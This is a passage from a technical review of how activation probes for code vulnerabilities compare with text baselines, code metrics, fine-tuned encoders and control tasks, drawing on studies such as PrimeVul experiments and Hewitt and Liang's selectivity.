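| PDBERT | 0.195 | 0.134 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 0.186 | 0.132 |
| LineVul | 0.185 | 0.117 |
| StarCoder 2 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Random guessing | 0.044 | 0.023 |

None of the language models did significantly better than the metrics. The number of local variables alone gave over 90% of the F1 score of all 23 metrics combined. The likely reason is that long functions have more room for mistakes and nearly all of PrimeVul's secure functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, so a count that grows with length can tell many of them apart.

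Classifiers can score equally while using different information, so Weissberg and colleagues tested whether these classifiers use the same information. Linear regressions on the second-to-last layer of the language models predicted most metrics well. For UniXcoder, they explained 91% of the variance in the logarithm of the syntax tree's size. Adding the metrics to the models' features changed F1 by less than 0.14 percentage points on average.

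That is conditional probing in reverse. It shows that the metrics add almost nothing to the models' features, while a test of the models would measure what their features add to the metrics. The features also appear to add little to the metrics, since the combined classifiers scored about the same as the language models alone, and the best language model only matched the metrics.

In their last experiment, Weissberg and colleagues took the previous and next versions of each function from its project's history and compared how much a model's prediction changed between versions with how much the metrics changed. A linear combination of the metric changes explained 42% of the variance in UniXcoder's prediction changes, 38% in PDBERT's and 25% in LineVul's. It explained almost none of the variance for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

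Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependence, which is a strong term for the evidence. A commit that adds a bounds check changes the number of branches and the vocabulary as well as the flaw, and any of these changes may have affected the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that hidden variables could distort the estimate in either direction, and they suspect that the larger models use other simple features, because deeper analysis should have given those models better scores. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

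Chiu (2026), in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, combined token features and five code metrics in one logistic regression. The token features were TF-IDF weights for single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the metrics included the number of lines and the nesting depth. The data came from Devign, a set of functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects.

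| Features | AUPRC, random split | AUPRC, trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics only | 0.638 | 0.434 |
| Tokens and token pairs | 0.638 | 0.423 |
| Both | 0.642 | 0.436 |
| Chance | 0.456 | 0.426 |

All versions do clearly better than chance with a random split, but they lose almost all of that advantage when the test functions come from the other project. A probe evaluated on Devign with a random split could likewise get much of its score from cues that are useless in any other program.

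Chiu removed comments before computing the metrics but left them in for the token features, and a comment can reveal the label. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from SARD in which a comment beginning with "FLAW" marks the vulnerable version and one beginning with "FIX" marks the repaired version. A bag-of-tokens classifier can tell the two versions apart from those words alone. Comments in real projects are less explicit, but they may mention an overflow or a fix. Chiu calls a test without comments a necessary next step.

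Comments can inflate a probe's score too, because the language model processes them along with the code. Removing them for only the probe or only the text classifier would create a gap in scores unrelated to how the model represents security.

Chiu also replaced every name in the test functions with a single placeholder. On the random split, AUPRC for single tokens fell from 0.634 to 0.525. But it also fell for metrics alone, from 0.638 to 0.550, although renaming should not change line counts or nesting depth. Chiu does not explain this, so the drop for single tokens is weak evidence about the importance of names.

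### Fine-tuned code encoders

During pretraining, an encoder such as CodeBERT learns tasks such as filling in hidden tokens. To turn it into a detector, researchers add a small classifier on top and train both on labelled functions. Unlike training a probe, this also changes the encoder's weights, of which UniXcoder has about 125 million. Weissberg and colleagues made ten passes over the training data and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation functions.

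These encoders accept only a limited amount of text. In *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), CodeBERT received only the first 510 tokens of each function, so it could not detect a flaw that appeared later. A current language model can process the whole function, so a probe on its activations could outperform an encoder on long functions merely because the model received more of the text.

Fine-tuned models scored much higher on early datasets than on later, better ones. Ding and colleagues report that StarCoder 2 had an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul and 0.03 on PrimeVul. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite scores of 0.18 to 0.21 from the same work for 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on PrimeVul, so the model that scored 0.03 was probably trained on other data. Even 0.21 is far below 0.68, and PrimeVul differs from BigVul mainly in having cleaner labels, no duplicates and a split by date.

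More recent scores on PrimeVul seem to contradict this. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), CodeBERT reached an F1 of 0.92 on BigVul and 0.74 on PrimeVul, and UniXcoder reached 0.94 and 0.77. The UniXcoder score on PrimeVul is almost four times the 0.207 that Weissberg and colleagues measured.

The share of vulnerable functions in the test data can explain most of that difference. CodeBERT's accuracy and F1 on BigVul were both 0.92, which is possible only if about half of the test functions are vulnerable. The PrimeVul test set was probably balanced in the same way. Suppose a classifier flags 77% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the secure ones. On balanced data its F1 is 0.77. If only 3% of the functions are vulnerable, only about 9% of the functions it flags are vulnerable, and its F1 drops to 0.17. The two UniXcoder scores may therefore come from detectors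 of similar quality. A probe's F1 can be compared with a published baseline's only if both test sets have the same share of vulnerable functions.

Telling a vulnerable function from its fix is a harder test. *VulTriage* (2026) lists four possible outcomes for each pair: the detector labels both functions correctly, calls both vulnerable, calls both benign, or swaps the labels. In results collected by Cichoń and Dmitruk, the 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on PrimeVul labelled both functions correctly in only 1.6 to 3.0% of pairs and called both benign in 84 to 88%. In another comparison, LineVul had an F1 of 0.64 but labelled both functions correctly in 2% of pairs. Calling every function vulnerable in the same comparison gave an F1 of 0.67 and no correct pairs.

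Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, so these figures are far below chance. They are this low because near-identical functions get near-identical scores, which usually fall on the same side of the threshold. A detector could still rank the vulnerable version slightly higher each time. In the earlier example with the web shop and the packet parser, a threshold of 0.55 gets only one of the three pairs right, although the ranking is perfect. Comparing such a pair score with a probe's within-pair ranking would therefore be unfair.

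The encoders still do poorly when they only have to score vulnerable code above its repaired version. The paper *Mitigating fix reversal* uses "fix reversal" to mean scoring the repaired version higher. Of the methods it compares, only its own, CFVul, avoided severe reversal, and even CFVul ranked just 59.4% of pairs correctly. Among functions of similar length, CFVul's AUROC was 0.675, barely above CodeBERT's 0.670.

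Function size probably explains part of the reversal. Weissberg and colleagues found that detectors tended to give larger and more complex functions higher scores. A fix often adds code, which raises the score when the fix should lower it. Relying on size can therefore help a classifier tell vulnerable functions from unrelated secure ones, but put it below chance on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. An activation probe that relied on size would have the same problem.

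Fine-tuned encoders do poorly on pairs, but the code text evidently contains much useful information that they don't use. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that the best language model without task-specific training labels about 22% of pairs correctly on any released pair set. A system of several models that first writes down what the code is supposed to guarantee reached 64% on 435 PrimeVul pairs.

It is unclear whether a fine-tuned encoder counts as a surface baseline, because in principle it can compute data flow, the order of checks and much else that word counts don't capture. If researchers freeze the encoder's weights and train only a classifier on top, that classifier is an activation probe on a different, smaller model, and the comparison is between two learned representations. A fine-tuned encoder is better described as another learned representation that has had extra training for the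 task.

On PrimeVul, UniXcoder scored the same as a classifier that used only 23 code metrics, which count aspects of size and complexity, and its predictions correlated with those metrics. Beating UniXcoder on this dataset is therefore hardly stronger evidence for a probe than beating the metrics classifier. Researchers can check whether this holds for their own data by training a metrics classifier alongside the encoder. If the encoder does clearly better, it has learned something beyond size and complexity, and beating it is stronger evidence for the probe.

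Training data also affects how strong the encoder is. The *VulTriage* experiments include encoders trained on PrimeVul's full training set of 175,797 functions, 4,862 of them vulnerable, and others trained only on 3,789 vulnerable functions and as many benign counterparts. The first group has learned mainly to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated code, so an encoder from it would be at a disadvantage as a baseline for a probe trained on pairs.

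### Static analysers

A static analyser can serve as a baseline in two ways, the simpler of which is to use its output directly as the prediction. Weissberg and colleagues ran Semgrep and an older tool, RATS, on PrimeVul, computed a weighted sum of warnings and errors for each function, and flagged functions above a threshold. The best F1 was 0.142, well above that of random guessing but below that of the code metrics.

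Alternatively, each of the analyser's rules can become a feature that counts how often the rule fires in a function. A logistic regression then learns from the labelled functions how much weight to give each rule. For example, a rule that warns about every call to `memcpy` is wrong about the repaired version of `set_name` when its warning is taken as the verdict, but as a feature it still indicates that the function copies memory, which may be useful together with the number of `if` statements.

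The verdict shows whether existing rules recognise the flaws. Apart from a threshold, it doesn't depend on the dataset's labels, so a probe may beat it partly by learning the dataset's peculiarities. A classifier trained on the findings can learn them too, which makes it the fairer baseline. Neither baseline is much use if an analyser also supplied the labels, because the comparison would then be circular.

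Risse and colleagues point out that analysers restricted to single functions often raise false alarms because they have no access to the callers, which may rule out the dangerous input. A low score on isolated functions is therefore weak evidence of how the tool performs on a whole program.

### Edits that remove the flaw or only a surface cue

Scores on unchanged code do not show which properties a detector responds to. Researchers can learn more by editing the test functions and checking whether the prediction changes.

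Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, tested classifiers by changing only variable names. They collected names that occur often in vulnerable training functions but never in secure ones, and vice versa. They then gave each test function names from the opposite class, which doesn't change its behaviour. In one example, CodeBERT gave an FFmpeg function with a memory leak a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. After the renaming, the probability fell to 0.23, although the leak was still there.

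CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.52 on Devign and from 0.36 to 0.21 on BigVul when the code was given the five most frequent names from the opposite class. Random names had almost no effect on Devign and lowered the BigVul score only to 0.32, so a robustness test with random names would have missed most of the model's dependence on names.

Rahman and colleagues also inserted calls to library functions typical of the opposite class, behind a condition that is never true, so the program never executes them. UniXcoder's F1 still fell from 0.63 to 0.34 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.11 on BigVul. Other dead code lowered its F1 by no more than 0.02.

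Das and colleagues went further and removed the flaw itself. In one of their SARD examples, a program reserves 10 bytes and then copies ten integers into that space, which overflows it. Reserving 9 bytes instead keeps the flaw, while reserving enough space for all ten integers removes it. A detector that responds to the overflow should keep its prediction after the first edit and change it after the second.

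They tested five detectors trained on SARD with such edits for ten types of flaw. Edits that preserved the flaw should not change the predictions, and they changed only about 2%. But after edits that removed the flaw, the detectors still classified the code as vulnerable in about 84% of cases. The predictions of LineVul, the only CodeBERT-type detector among the five, never changed after either kind of edit. A detector whose predictions never change gets a perfect score on the flaw-preserving edits, so that score means little without the results on the flaw-removing edits.

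Das and colleagues traced one surface cue to its origin. They inserted `if(0==1) return;`, which does nothing, at the start of each function. Recall of vulnerable functions then fell by 29 and 21 points for two detectors that work on program graphs. In 326 SARD files, the repaired version contains a similar condition that can never be true, and the detectors had apparently learned to treat such a condition as a sign of a fix.

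SARD's many synthetic programs make this kind of shortcut especially easy to learn, and a detector trained on more varied code might respond better when the flaw is removed. Researchers can also test activation probes this way by running a language model on the edited functions. Moving the bounds check in `set_name` below the call to `memcpy` is a useful edit because it leaves the word counts and most code metrics unchanged. If a probe reliably scores the edited version as more vulnerable, word counts cannot explain the difference.

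## What do control tasks and selectivity add to a text baseline?

A text baseline does not show how much of the probe's score comes from the probe itself. A probe with enough weights and training examples can learn a task from any vectors that identify the text, even if the language model computed nothing relevant. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn this way.

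### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from ELMo's vector for that word in its sentence. The training data were 39,832 English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. A probe could do well by identifying each word and memorising its most common tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe can learn to label as a verb without any information about its role in the sentence.

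To measure how well a probe can learn such a list, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as in the real data, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "walk" is assigned "preposition", it counts as a preposition in every training and test sentence. No language model can have learned this assignment in advance, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. The probe can only guess the tags of words missing from the training sentences, so its highest possible score depends on how many of the test words occur there.

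Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
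| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

All six probes predict the real tags about equally well. But the large neural networks learned the random tags almost as well, so their 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's score is better evidence, although even this probe can memorise a lot, since it scored 71.2% on the random tags.

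Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting what a probe can memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and hidden layers during training, was the most common method at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of the two-layer network from 4.2 to 3.4. Cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also helped, but only with the right settings. They conclude that the usual neural probes are far larger than necessary and that linear probes are the most selective without searching for settings.

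Linear probes do apparently miss some of the information about sentence structure. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, neural network probes remained more accurate than linear ones even after Hewitt and Liang had chosen every probe's settings for selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang's neural probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while their linear probe was less prone to this. They suspect that the neural probe combined two facts, that the word is part of a name and that it ends in "s". A vulnerability probe could similarly predict an overflow by combining "copies memory" and "contains no `if`", even if the model itself never computed whether there was an overflow. A linear probe could do this too, because it can add the two signals.

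There is no general threshold for good selectivity. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a neural probe on another language model, RoBERTa. The probe reached 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, a selectivity of 33 points, compared with 4.5 or less for Hewitt and Liang's large networks. Part of the difference may arise because Starace and colleagues trained on the random tags for only as many steps as the real task had taken, and memorising random tags can take longer.

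### A probe can pass one test and fail the other

A control task tests whether the probe itself could have learned the labels, while a text baseline tests whether the labels can be predicted from the surface of the text. Two invented cases show that the two tests can give different results.

In the first case, the vulnerable functions are usually shorter than the secure ones. A linear probe classifies 85% of all the functions correctly. When all functions from the same project share one random label, the probe gets only 54% right, so it has little ability to memorise. But a classifier that receives only the number of lines also gets 85%. The probe is probably using information about length in the activations, and its high selectivity doesn't rule this out.

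In the second case, every function contains the same call to `memcpy` and the same bounds check, and is vulnerable only if the check comes after the call. A bag-of-tokens classifier gets 50% accuracy. The probe, a large neural network that receives the unpooled states of all tokens in order, gets 95%, but it also gets 94% on random project labels. It beats the text baseline by 45 points, but it could have done this by locating `if` and `memcpy` and comparing their positions itself.

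| Case | Probe | Text baseline | Probe on control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions are shorter | 85% | 85% | 54% |
| Check comes too late | 95% | 50% | 94% |

A better text baseline would also have exposed the problem in the second case. If the same neural network also reaches 95% on the plain token sequence, the language model's computation was unnecessary. Control tasks therefore matter most when the probe is a more powerful classifier than the baseline, and less when both are logistic regressions.

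### Why shuffled labels reveal little about code

Hewitt and Liang's method works because the same words occur in the training and test data. But insecurity labels apply to whole functions or programs, and after researchers remove duplicates, no test function occurs in the training data. If each function gets a random label, nothing the probe memorises in training helps it on the test data, so every probe scores at chance on the control task, however powerful it is. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 50 points.

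A probe with this chance score can still have a great capacity to memorise. Suppose a probe receives 4,096 coordinates for each of 100 training functions. Unless the vectors happen to be linearly dependent, a linear classifier can fit all $2^{100}$ possible labellings of these functions. It would get 100% on the random training labels and about 50% on the test labels.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained a neural probe on the vectors for pairs of country names to predict whether the two countries share a border. As a control, they shuffled the labels ten times. The control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 add almost no information to the raw accuracies of 0.81 to 0.87.

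Descriptions of control tasks sometimes omit the requirement that every occurrence of an input get the same label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. Someone who applied this description to code would probably end up with shuffled labels.

Shuffled labels can still reveal errors in an experiment. If researchers choose the best of 32 layers by its score on 100 test functions, they will get a score above chance even when the labels are random. If each layer's errors were independent, the best layer would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual average would be lower. Cichoń and Dmitruk got 0.42 to 0.50 with shuffled labels. These scores give no sign of this problem, but they don't show how much the probes could memorise.

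### Labels for code that are random but repeatable

A useful control for code needs a unit that recurs in different functions, such as a project, a library call or a prompt. The control then has four steps:

1. Assign each function to a unit, for example the project it comes from.
2. Draw one random label for each unit, keeping the real proportion of vulnerable examples.
3. Give that label to every function in the unit.
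4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same layer, pooling and penalty, and test it on new functions from the same units.

In the earlier example, the control might randomly label the packet parser's functions "secure" and the web shop's "vulnerable", whatever flaws they have. For library calls, it might assign "secure" to `memcpy` and "vulnerable" to `strcpy`. A function that contains both needs a fixed rule, such as taking the label of whichever call comes first. If there are only a few units, the random labels may match the real pattern. With four calls, any given assignment has a 1 in 16 chance of being drawn, so it is better to average the results over several random assignments.

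High accuracy on the control task would show that the activations identify the unit and that the probe can store an arbitrary label for each one. The probe could then also score well on the real task by learning which projects or calls tend to be labeled "vulnerable". The control shows only that this is possible, and how much it would help depends on the dataset. Memorizing projects cannot help the probe rank a vulnerable function against its fixed version, but it could help a lot in a collection where some projects have many more vulnerable functions than others.

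A grouped split by project keeps every test project out of the training data, so accuracy on the project control would be at chance by design. Researchers would need a second split that divides each project's functions between training and test data, and they would have to measure accuracy on the real task on that split too before subtracting control accuracy. If 90% of the test functions come from projects in the training data and the labels are balanced, the highest expected control accuracy is $0.9+0.1\times0.5=0.95$. Library calls recur across projects, so a control based on them works with the usual grouped split.

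The text baseline is also worth running on the control task. Suppose a probe scores 80% on the real labels and a TF-IDF classifier scores 72%. If the probe also scores 90% to the classifier's 75% on random project labels, it is better at recognising projects, and its lead on the real task may come from that. If TF-IDF recognises the projects equally well, this explanation is less likely. TF-IDF should recognise library calls almost perfectly, because the name of each call is one of its features.

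For code that a model writes, the natural unit for assigning random labels is the prompt. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes probes that use the model's state just before it starts writing to predict whether the code will work and be secure. The data contain many slightly altered versions of prompts. Giving each original prompt one random label, shared by all its versions, would test how well the probe can identify the prompt.

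### Position as a shortcut in chains of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, solved a similar problem with two different controls. They took the hidden state at each token of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and inserted that state into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state alone and tested it on new questions.

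Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain. The first control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate at that position but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes.

| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
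|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random position labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against shuffled labels | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The first control measures how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions, and the second measures how much the actual pattern of positions helps it. Scores on the two can differ widely. On a task that involves tracking three shuffled objects, the Qwen probe reached 0.802 on the real labels, 0.711 on random position labels and 0.532 on shuffled ones. The probe could read position from the states fairly well, but position helped little in predicting the real label.

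Neither control tests whether the words of the reasoning already reveal the answer. A probe may recover the answer from a state because the model has just written that answer down. Testing for this requires a text baseline, since a classifier that receives only the text up to that point might predict the answer equally well.

The second control is easy to apply to code by shuffling the real labels within each project. Suppose project A has 30 vulnerable and 10 secure functions, and project B has 10 vulnerable and 30 secure ones. A classifier that only recognises the project can get 75% right by predicting each project's more common label. Shuffling within projects preserves these proportions, so the control probe can also get about 75%. A probe with 80% accuracy on the real labels is 30 points above chance, but only 5 points above this control.

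With one random label per project, the control probe might get 100%, and selectivity would be −20. The probe trained on the real labels could still have learned something about flaws, because the random labels are easier to predict when every function in a project has the same one. Shuffling labels within projects therefore gives a better estimate of how much of the score projects explain. The same method works for length if researchers group functions of similar length and shuffle the labels within each group.

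When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the other tasks, they used only the shuffled control, because one task's random position labels are unrelated to another's. The control probes scored 0.518 and 0.507 on average, while the real probes scored 0.663 and 0.630. A test on new projects also calls for only the shuffled control, with length groups in place of positions, because a random label for an old project is useless in a new one.

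### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, since its labels are random. Li and colleagues challenge this by replacing the classifier with a prompt, a trained prefix of 200 artificial token vectors that leads GPT-2 itself to produce the part of speech. On the GPT-2 with random weights mentioned earlier, this method got only 13.1% of the tags right, far fewer than logistic regression or a neural probe. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the prompt learns very little on its own.

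But the prompt did very well on the control task when GPT-2 had its trained weights:

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| Neural probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

The prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, although it learned least from the untrained model. All three were much worse at learning random tags from the untrained model than from the trained one. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on both the representations and the probe.

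That seems right, but control tasks can still be useful. No model contains the random assignment, but the probe has to identify the word to apply it, and some representations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang used this to compare two layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from making the word easier to identify, and that the second may represent parts of speech at least as well.

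Selectivity is safest for comparing different probes on the same activations. In a comparison across layers, a later layer's lower accuracy on random project labels may only mean that the names typical of each project are harder to extract from that layer.

The test on an untrained model doesn't cleanly measure the prompt's capacity either. The prefix works through all of GPT-2's layers, so random weights remove most of what it uses to solve a task. Li and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that the noise in a random model keeps the prefix from learning.

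### Measuring effort and error instead of accuracy

Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the vectors that enter ELMo's first contextual layer. The large neural probe got 96.3% accuracy on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. With other settings, accuracy was sometimes higher on the real tags.

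Their alternative is description length, the cost in bits of sending the labels to a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these examples, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block of labels more cheaply. They train again on everything sent so far and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived. If the blocks end at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length in bits is

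$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

For example, take 80 functions in blocks that end at 10, 20, 40 and 80. Two classifiers give the correct labels these invented probabilities:

| Functions | Activation probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
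| 11–20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 21–40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 41–80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Total length | 31 bits | 44 bits |

Both are equally good by the end, but the probe reached that level with fewer examples. With so little data, the result may depend on the order of the examples, so averaging over several orders would be sensible.

In Voita and Titov's experiment, encoding the real tags took 173 kilobits and encoding the random ones took 302, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the figures were 96 and 515. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten probe settings tested. A second version of the method directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they take to encode. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it kept 33 to 75 units per layer for the real tags and 137 to 481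 for the random ones.

Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the labels, whatever it learns them from. If the length of the source code predicts "vulnerable", that rule is easy to learn and gives a short description length. The text baseline therefore needs its own description length for comparison.

Liétard and colleagues use another measure, probe error reduction, for predictions that are numbers instead of categories:

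$$\text{PER}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

One study trained probes to predict where cities lie and measured their average error in kilometres. It scored each probe by how much lower its error was on the real task than on the control task, as a fraction of the control error. A score of 1 means no error, 0 means no improvement over the control, and a negative score means the probe did worse on the real task. A neural probe reduced the control error by 58.5% with the larger version of BERT, 42.4% with GPT-2, and 66.6% with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

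The measure is the share of the control's error that disappears when the labels are real, and it would suit a probe that predicts how severe a flaw is. But Liétard and colleagues' control shuffles the targets, so, like shuffled labels for code, it doesn't test whether the probe could have memorised something that recurs. The formula also works for accuracy if the control is repeatable. For Hewitt and Liang's figures, it gives 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.63 for the network with one large hidden layer.

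### Probes on untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels and removes the language model's training. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, did this for networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. They combined pretrained word vectors using random weights and trained only a logistic regression on the result. Over ten tasks, the best random network was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, which was trained on labelled pairs of sentences, and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which was also trained.

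Random networks did best on tasks that depend on particular words. When the classifier had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, a random network reached 97.1%, compared with 93.5% for InferSent. Training helped more when word order mattered. The best random network reached 62.9% at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, compared with 69.4% for SkipThought. A flaw that depends on a late bounds check is more like the word-order task, so it is a better test for an effect of training than a flaw that a single function name reveals.

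Wieting and Kiela also found that the number of coordinates matters. Averaging 300-coordinate word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy in classifying questions by type. Expanding them to 4,096 coordinates with random weights raised this to 88.8%, although the expansion adds no information about language. An activation probe with thousands of coordinates may have a similar advantage over a text baseline with only 23 code metrics. Comparing the probe with one trained on an untrained copy of the same model removes that advantage, because the copy's activations have the same size and go through the same pooling.

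The comparison isolates different effects depending on how much of the model is random. If researchers keep the trained word vectors, the gap measures what the model gains from learning to process context. If they reset every weight, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-2, the gap measures the effect of all its training. *INSPECT* (2023) makes an intermediate comparison between models trained on source code and a BERT model that was not. This comes closer to isolating the effect of training on code, though the models may differ in other ways too.

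Similar probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks can be misleading. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe got 96.3% of the parts of speech right, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the untrained network could rely more on word identity, while the second layer apparently offered more information about parts of speech themselves. Voita and Titov found a similar contrast with another neural probe. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but encoding the real tags took 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones.

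Cichoń and Dmitruk did not run a probe on an untrained network of the same architecture, and they list this among the limitations of their vulnerability experiments. Such a probe would receive the same code as their TF-IDF baseline, but use the same coordinates and pooling as the real probe. If the probe on the trained model still did better, the model's training would explain the difference. The model could have learned about memory safety or about the typical wording of security fixes, so the comparison would still need vulnerable and secure functions with matching surface cues.

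## Have vulnerability probes beaten text classifiers so far?

Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a word-count text classifier on the same pairs of functions and data splits as their activation probes. All of the probes ranked more pairs correctly than the classifier, but a rule that calls the shorter function vulnerable did better than any probe. Other studies mostly compare a probe with the same model's answers to a prompt, which does not test for surface cues.

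### Probes and word counts on the same pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe experiments use 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions from a pool of 5,705. Of these 1,000 pairs, 423 come from PrimeVul and 367 from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws that automated testing found in open-source projects. The rest come from commits that fixed disclosed vulnerabilities. Researchers had reproduced the flaw in half of the 1,000 pairs by running the program, so those labels are more reliable than labels based on a commit alone.

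Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 67 open models on these functions, most with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, and trained a mean-pooled probe at each layer. They divided the pairs into five groups by project, trained the probes and the TF-IDF classifier on four groups, and scored the fifth. They repeated this for each group so that every pair got a score.

| Classifier | Within-pair ranking |
|---|---|
| Shorter function is vulnerable | 0.875 or 0.91 |
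| Probes, best layer of each of 67 models | 0.758–0.834 |
| TF-IDF | 0.728 |
| Probes trained on shuffled labels | 0.42–0.50 |

The length rule beats the best probe on both figures the paper gives for it, 0.91 in the main text and 0.875 in an appendix. The paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure follows from the data, because the repaired function is longer in 87.5% of pairs. The higher one may come from a different measure of length, such as characters instead of tokens.

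The probes' scores hardly depend on model size. The probe on Qwen3 scored 0.805 with the 1.7-billion-parameter version and 0.816 with the 14-billion one. If the probes measured how well a model understands memory safety, larger models would probably have a clearer advantage. The similar scores suggest that the probes detect something even a small model computes easily, which could be a basic security feature or a general sign that a patch has added code.

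### How length gives the answer away

The length rule works because many fixes in C add a check, as in `set_name`. A mean-pooled probe can use the same cue.

An average of hidden states contains information about length. With $T$ tokens, the average is

$$a=\frac{1}{T}\left(h_1+\sum_{i=2}^{T}h_i\right).$$

In a model that processes text from left to right, the first state $h_1$ depends only on the first token. If every input starts with the same token, $h_1$ is the same vector for every function, and its contribution to the average shrinks as $1/T$. A linear probe can use this contribution to measure length if $h_1$ differs enough from the other states.

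Within-pair ranking makes such a cue very powerful. If a function has 1,000 tokens and its fix adds 10, $1/T$ falls by only about 1%. That change is negligible compared with the differences between unrelated functions, which may have 50 tokens or 5,000. But the two versions of one function are otherwise nearly identical, and within-pair ranking counts a tiny difference in scores as fully as a large one. A classifier that used only length could therefore rank 87.5% of pairs correctly and still have an AUROC close to 0.5.

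The 125 pairs in which the patch made the function shorter are a good test of whether a probe uses only length. A probe that did would get all of these pairs wrong, while one that detected the flaw regardless of length would do about as well on them as on the others. The probes score between 0.41 and 0.64 on these pairs, with a median of 0.55, and TF-IDF scores 0.45. A probe that scores 0.55 here and 0.81 overall must score about 0.85 on the other 875 pairs. So the probes use something besides length, but it helps little when the patch shortens the function.

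Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude from this that the probe's signal tracks added code. The training data may be the reason, since the repair adds code in seven out of eight training pairs. A probe trained on equal numbers of patches that do and don't add code might learn something different.

### What the probe adds to length

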